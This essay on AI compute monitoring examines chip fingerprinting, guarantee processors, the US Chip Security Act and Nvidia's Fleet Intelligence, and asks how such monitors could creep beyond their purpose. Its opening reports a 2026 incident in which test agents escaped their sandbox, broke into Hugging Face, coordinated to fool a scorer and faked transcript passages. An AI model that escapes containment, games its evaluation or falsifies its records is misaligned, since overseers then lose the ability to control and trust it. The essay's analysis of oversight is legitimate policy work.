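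In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running in an internal test of their hacking skills and had meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI's technical report that August says they began to exploit a flaw in a piece of shared software on 8 July to get out. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

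*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

A count of training compute would not have shown any of this, because the harm came from running models that OpenAI had already trained. The models' size would not have stood out either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model, an internal prototype, as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", another OpenAI model involved in the incident.

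The attack also needed little computing by the standards of training. Suppose, generously, that each of the 1,200 agents processed 100 million word fragments, and that each fragment took 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP. The total would be

$$1{,}200 \times 10^8 \times 10^{12} = 1.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or just over 1% of the European line. These figures are invented, but even if they were ten times too low, the attack would disappear in the accounts of a large data centre. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave small-scale uses out of their framework, and admit that a powerful model may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous.

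There had been warning signs during training in May, when agents left notes for one another in the same software. By 26 May, some had used it to reach the internet. These signs were in what the agents wrote and did, but the amount of computing would have looked normal. To work out what happened in July, the investigators needed about 1,300 full transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the messages.

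### The pressure to widen

After an incident like this, governments would want a compute monitor to collect more information. They reacted similarly in 1991, when Iraq's secret programme showed how little inspectors could learn from nuclear accounts. The case for wider monitoring would be stronger in one respect, because Iraq had hidden its programme from the inspectors, whereas OpenAI could have truthfully declared every chip and training run and the break-in would still have happened.

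Reading agents' transcripts for bad behaviour would also be a bigger change than the one to nuclear inspections after 1991, because nuclear inspectors kept their purpose. A monitor set up to find large undeclared training runs would be taking on a new purpose, and unless governments adopted it openly, this would be function creep. Transcripts from ordinary customers' agents could also contain the customers' business plans and private letters, which would interest the police far more than a count of FLOP.

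A narrow regime can still succeed without catching everything. Nuclear accountancy does not prevent reactor accidents, and nobody considers it a failure for that. A monitor that found a secret training run at three times the European compute threshold would have done its job, even if it had missed the attack on Hugging Face.

More data might not have stopped the attack. OpenAI had access to the agents' logs all along. On 27 June one of its security tools raised an alarm about the hacking test, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. The company took the compromised software offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. It noticed the activity behind the break-in only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion. To stop the attack, an outside monitor with the same logs would have had to understand them faster than OpenAI did. METR had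 to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls unreliable, and about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained passages that the agents had faked.

Monitors could also get access to contents after something has gone wrong, as researchers did in the investigation. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, on seven agreed questions about a period of less than three weeks, and OpenAI could redact what they published. Baker and colleagues likewise propose that a monitor examine particular staff, sites or activities more closely only after an ambiguous finding. Both arrangements collect much less than permanent access to everyone's transcripts would. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and in July the victim announced it before OpenAI made the connection.

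A narrow regime is also harder to defend if most of the danger moves outside its purpose. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on large training runs, yet they call the size of a run "unlikely to remain a sufficient proxy" for danger. They expect substantial danger to come from further training of existing models and from inference. A regime that counted only large training runs could then stay within its original purpose and still become useless, and its members would have good reason to widen it.

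## Who would hold compute data, and what hardware could keep hidden

No AI company would willingly let a rival country's inspectors read its models, and the inspectors could hardly accept the company's word about how it had used its chips. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by building the monitor into the chips, so that inspectors get an answer about a training run and little else.

### Fingerprints of a model

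Much of this work goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) by Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard. He wanted one country to be able to check that another was not secretly training a large model, without learning confidential details of the models the other country was allowed to train.

In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware, its built-in software, occasionally computes and stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The company keeps a full record of the training run. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the company to match each one to a declared run. The company proves that its record is genuine by repeating parts of the training. If a fingerprint matches nothing, the chip has done undeclared work. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly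 stockpile them.

Random checks make this cheap. Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for one run, and each of those has stored at least one fingerprint. If inspectors check 300 chips, the chance that they pick at least one from the secret run is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

A fingerprint alone reveals little more than a gram weight in a nuclear ledger, but it can confirm a guess. A model's weights stop changing once training ends, so if a government banned a model that anyone could download, it could compute the model's fingerprints and search chip logs, originally meant to detect secret training, for people who had run it. The government would need to know how the model was arranged in memory, and engineers could make the search harder by mixing a secret number into each fingerprint.

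The company's record of the run is far more sensitive, so Shavit wanted the calculations repeated on computers that both sides trusted. How much his scheme can keep hidden therefore depends largely on whether anyone can build such computers.

### Confidential computing and guarantee processors

Part of the technology is already on sale. Confidential computing uses encryption to hide data from the owner of the machine that processes it, so a hospital can rent a chip without showing patients' records to the cloud company. In a process called attestation, the chip can also sign a statement of which software it is running. An inspector could use this to confirm that a chip had run an approved program without seeing the data.

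Nvidia has sold AI chips with confidential computing since the H100 generation, but it did not design them to satisfy a suspicious government. Baker and colleagues warn of unsolved technical problems and "severe security challenges", including suppliers that one side does not trust. China, for example, would have to trust cryptographic keys issued by an American company. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract its keys and forge attestations, including some for Nvidia's chips. This attack matters more under a treaty than it does to a hospital that trusts its cloud company not to open up the server, because the party being monitored would own the building where the servers are kept.

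James Petrie and three colleagues proposed a more ambitious device in 2025, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitor what the chip did. It could check whether the chip had complied with an agreed rule and report only the result, much like the information barrier for plutonium. It could also enforce the rule by stopping the chip from running.

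Baker and colleagues treat FlexHEGs as one kind of network tap, a device that intercepts the data chips exchange. Some taps could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. Researchers still have to work out how to prove from the intercepted data that a group of chips did only the declared work. No chipmaker is publicly known to have put a guarantee processor into production.

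### Why an update can add a function

The plutonium barrier kept its software on chips that nobody could rewrite. AI hardware can't easily do the same, because engineers keep finding security holes that need patches, and developers keep changing how they train models. Petrie and colleagues called their device flexible because they wanted it to accept updates.

Anyone who can fix a device by updating it can also give it a new task. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) suggests hardware controls against the removal of a model's safety features, the theft of models, secret large-scale use, sanctions evasion, and misuse for weapons or cyberattacks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on training compute, licences that chips need to keep working, and perhaps remote shutdown of large clusters. Each of these controls might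 be justified, but a processor flexible enough to check the size of a training run might need only new software to check whether the customer was under sanctions.

A well-designed chip accepts new firmware only with a valid digital signature, so whoever holds the signing key controls what the monitor does. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI break into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after somebody else unlocked the phone. A chipmaker that held the only key to a worldwide compute monitor could expect similar demands, and many of them might be secret.

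The obvious way to stop one party from adding functions through an update is to require several parties to sign it. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for enforcement, under which more than one party would have to approve any action against a chip's owner. If both the United States and China had to sign each update, neither could add a function alone, but either could use its veto to block an urgent security patch. Even a hostile update could not recover data the chips had never stored.

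### A regulator, an alliance or an international agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how compute monitoring could begin with national regulators and grow into an international system. The possible owners differ in ways that matter for function creep:

| Owner | Who would employ the inspectors | Who would receive the data | Who could change the mandate |
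|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | One government | That government | Its legislature, and partly the regulator |
| Alliance-run body | Member governments or a joint staff | The allies | Governments with similar interests |
| "IAEA for AI" | The agency | The agency, which would report to member governments | Governments with conflicting interests |

A national regulator would be the easiest to set up. Belfield would have companies first report large training runs in advance, then report their security measures, and later let auditors see anonymised records of their data centre use. Although this expansion would be planned, regulators that began by receiving notices might eventually decide whether a company could release a model.

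Belfield cites Shavit for a narrow auditing method. The auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a random chip, and if no reply arrives in time, the chip may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. But an auditor who challenged the same chips every hour would build up a timetable of the company's work, just as an inspector could estimate a secret weight by repeating a yes-or-no test.

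An alliance could grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Belfield would add a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. Members would keep a register of chips and carry out random audits. Running the register jointly would do little to prevent new uses of it, because all the members would want to catch smugglers and few would lose if their intelligence services saw the data. Eurodac's members were in much the same position when they opened its fingerprint records to the police.

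A worldwide agency would be more likely to keep to its purpose, since China would object to a use that helped the American air force. Belfield thinks the AI chip industry suits an agency like the IAEA because many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for the sensitive nuclear goods he looks at. But that concentration also lets the United States and its allies restrict chips without asking China. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his plan for an allied AI project, and expects these institutions to take years or decades to set up.

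For now, there is little reason to think that the United States or China would accept foreign inspectors. American lawmakers are working on a chip-monitoring bill that does not cover chips inside the United States. The NPT also began by exempting the most powerful states, but an AI agency would not work with the same exemption. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Gomes quotes, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. (GPUs are the processors used in most AI data centres.) If both stayed out, the agency would inspect only about a tenth of the world total.

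### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act is narrower than most of these proposals because it concerns where chips are, not what they compute. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025 to stop chips from being smuggled to China. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) ("Chip security bill passes House Foreign Affairs Committee").

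On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the measure in the annual defence act, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the act.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June version by the bill's sponsor, is the clearest guide to the bill's content, though the final wording may differ. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be an inspection, a trusted company's statement that it still has its chips, or a location check by "ping".

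In a ping check, a server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2}\ \text{km}$$

away. A reply after two thousandths of a second puts it within 200 km. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by the research centre CSET that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A ping can therefore show that a chip is near Singapore and not in Shenzhen, but it can't pick out a building or show what the chip is doing.

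Huizenga's amendment allows much broader records. The Commerce Department could list each exported chip's location and "current end-user", and require anyone involved in its sale, shipping or security to supply the information. It could later demand additional mechanisms without another vote in Congress. One aim of these additions is to ensure "United States technology leadership", which is broad enough to justify many different mechanisms. Bits of Freedom's warning about inverted function creep applies here because a later use of the records for trade might already fall within the stated purpose.

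The amendment directs the department to prioritise protection against confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops additional mechanisms. But it has no explicit ban on other uses of the data, as Title 13 has for census answers. It adopts a secrecy rule from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but that rule mainly restricts release to the public, and the Secretary of Commerce can waive it in the national interest, so it would do little to keep the list from an intelligence agency.

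The amendment also adopts the 2018 act's exemption from most of the law on administrative procedure, including that law's provisions on judicial review. A federal judge relied partly on administrative procedure law when she ruled against the SAVE merger. People who objected to a new use of the chip records would therefore have one less way to challenge it in court.

The records have no end date either. The department's reviews of possible additions would stop after four rounds, but the tracking would continue. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031, so companies would presumably do most of the monitoring.

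### Nvidia's own monitor

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement.

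Fleet Intelligence collects more than a ping would. It gathers data on power, temperature, performance and configuration, according to daily.dev. A program on the customer's servers sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) ("Nvidia Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds") explains. The program is open source, so customers can read its code, but they can't see what Nvidia does with their data.

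Operators have good reason to record power use, since it helps them find faulty chips. But power readings can also reveal a training run, as they did in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. If Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence takes readings often enough, Nvidia could learn when a customer was training a model, and a government could order Nvidia to hand over the readings.

Nvidia's location software was optional for customers when first offered, according to Wccftech. About a year later, it became a requirement for foreign neoclouds. This is not clearly function creep, because location checks were part of the service from the start and Nvidia announced the change. But the neoclouds had no vote on it, so it was not an agreed second use either.

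Even a perfect location check would not detect remote use, which gives officials a reason to monitor more widely. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced rules on remote access, including a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. To enforce such rules, officials need to know who is renting the chips. If "current end-user" came to include those customers, the hardware list would become a record of who uses AI computing and where.

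### China's complaint about backdoors

China objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features, and claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

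Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and nobody has published evidence of one. That August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should have neither backdoors nor kill switches, but he distinguished these from optional software that the user controls. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds.

Chinese officials later blocked domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after security reviews, according to the investor site Parameter. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext. Still, it is reasonable to worry that a tracking system could acquire an off switch, because American and European researchers openly propose one.

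The same fear has affected the American bill. Huizenga's amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a location lock or physical changes to hardware, but it also does not forbid the Secretary to require them under other powers.

Foreign customers' fear of tracking also helps explain why the industry gave different answers in public and in private, since it gives a company reason not to advertise how easy tracking would be. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).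 Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account.

### Whether the companies could resist

The first companies subject to compute monitoring would be unusually powerful. Belfield expects international rules to concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. American manufacturers won secrecy for their census answers in 1909, and today's AI companies have at least as much influence as those manufacturers had. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign against a bill that would have given American buyers priority for its chips.

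But these companies would mostly defend their own interests. Huizenga's amendment exempts chip factories that only make other companies' designs, and it doesn't require tracking inside the United States. It gives no comparable protection to a small company in Malaysia that rents a few hundred chips. Large AI companies would fight to keep their models secret, but they might welcome inspections that exposed a foreign competitor, as German hauliers did with the truck toll.

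Trade officials, military planners and tax officials would all want the same records from the companies. Tax officials could compare a data centre's declared income with the number of chips it had and how busy they were. Military planners could use even a location accurate only to 20 miles, by matching it with satellite images of large buildings. Companies need export licences from these governments, and many also want their contracts, so resisting could be expensive.

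Customers who badly need Nvidia's chips will probably accept a monitor even if they dislike it, much as hauliers accept the toll. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, worried that the new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he told Martin that if Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it."

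They would have more bargaining power if other chips were as good. Huizenga's amendment requires a yearly assessment of foreign competitors and lets the Secretary waive the tracking rules if they burden American companies too much. This gives the government a reason to keep monitoring tolerable, but the waiver would protect sales and might not protect privacy.

### The verdict on each feature

"Available now" means that governments could adopt a feature with existing technology if they wanted to, even if none has.

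| Feature | Verdict | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal bar | Available now | The American bill has no explicit ban on other uses |
| Technical scoping | Crude location checks now; private checks on training with research | Neither side can yet fully trust the hardware |
| Need for cooperation | Unlikely while buyers have few alternatives | Customers need the chips more than the monitor needs their goodwill |
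| Shared ownership | Possible among allies; unlikely with both the United States and China | Allies have similar reasons to reuse the data |
| End date | Available now | Trackers and records can outlast the rule |
| Narrow data | Available now for counting chips; unlikely for rules on what models contain | Location and ownership are useful to many other agencies |

Legal limits on the use of chip records should come first because they don't require inventing anything. Congress could copy the structure of Title 13 by restricting the records to export enforcement, making them inadmissible for other purposes, and punishing officials who disclose them. Congress could later repeal those limits, so it would be safer to collect only the data needed to enforce the rule. For a location rule, that means collecting pings but not power or performance data.

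Hardware that limits what inspectors can learn will take longer to develop for rules about training. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence could provide some assurance sooner than their hardware proposals. But an engineer interviewed about a secret training run may also know the company's plans, and no device limits what the engineer can tell inspectors. If governments start monitoring before the hardware is ready, they will depend mostly on rules about what inspectors may ask and whom they may tell to keep monitoring within its purpose.

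An end date for monitoring is easy to write into law, but it would have to cover the equipment and the stored data as well as the inspectors' powers. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe their "Pause Button" as a temporary halt to large training runs, but the chips with built-in limits and the global register needed to enforce it would still exist after the halt ended. The law could require the register's keepers to delete it on a fixed date, and the chips could stop enforcing their limits unless all the parties signed a renewal. Any government that had already copied the register would still have the addresses listed in it.
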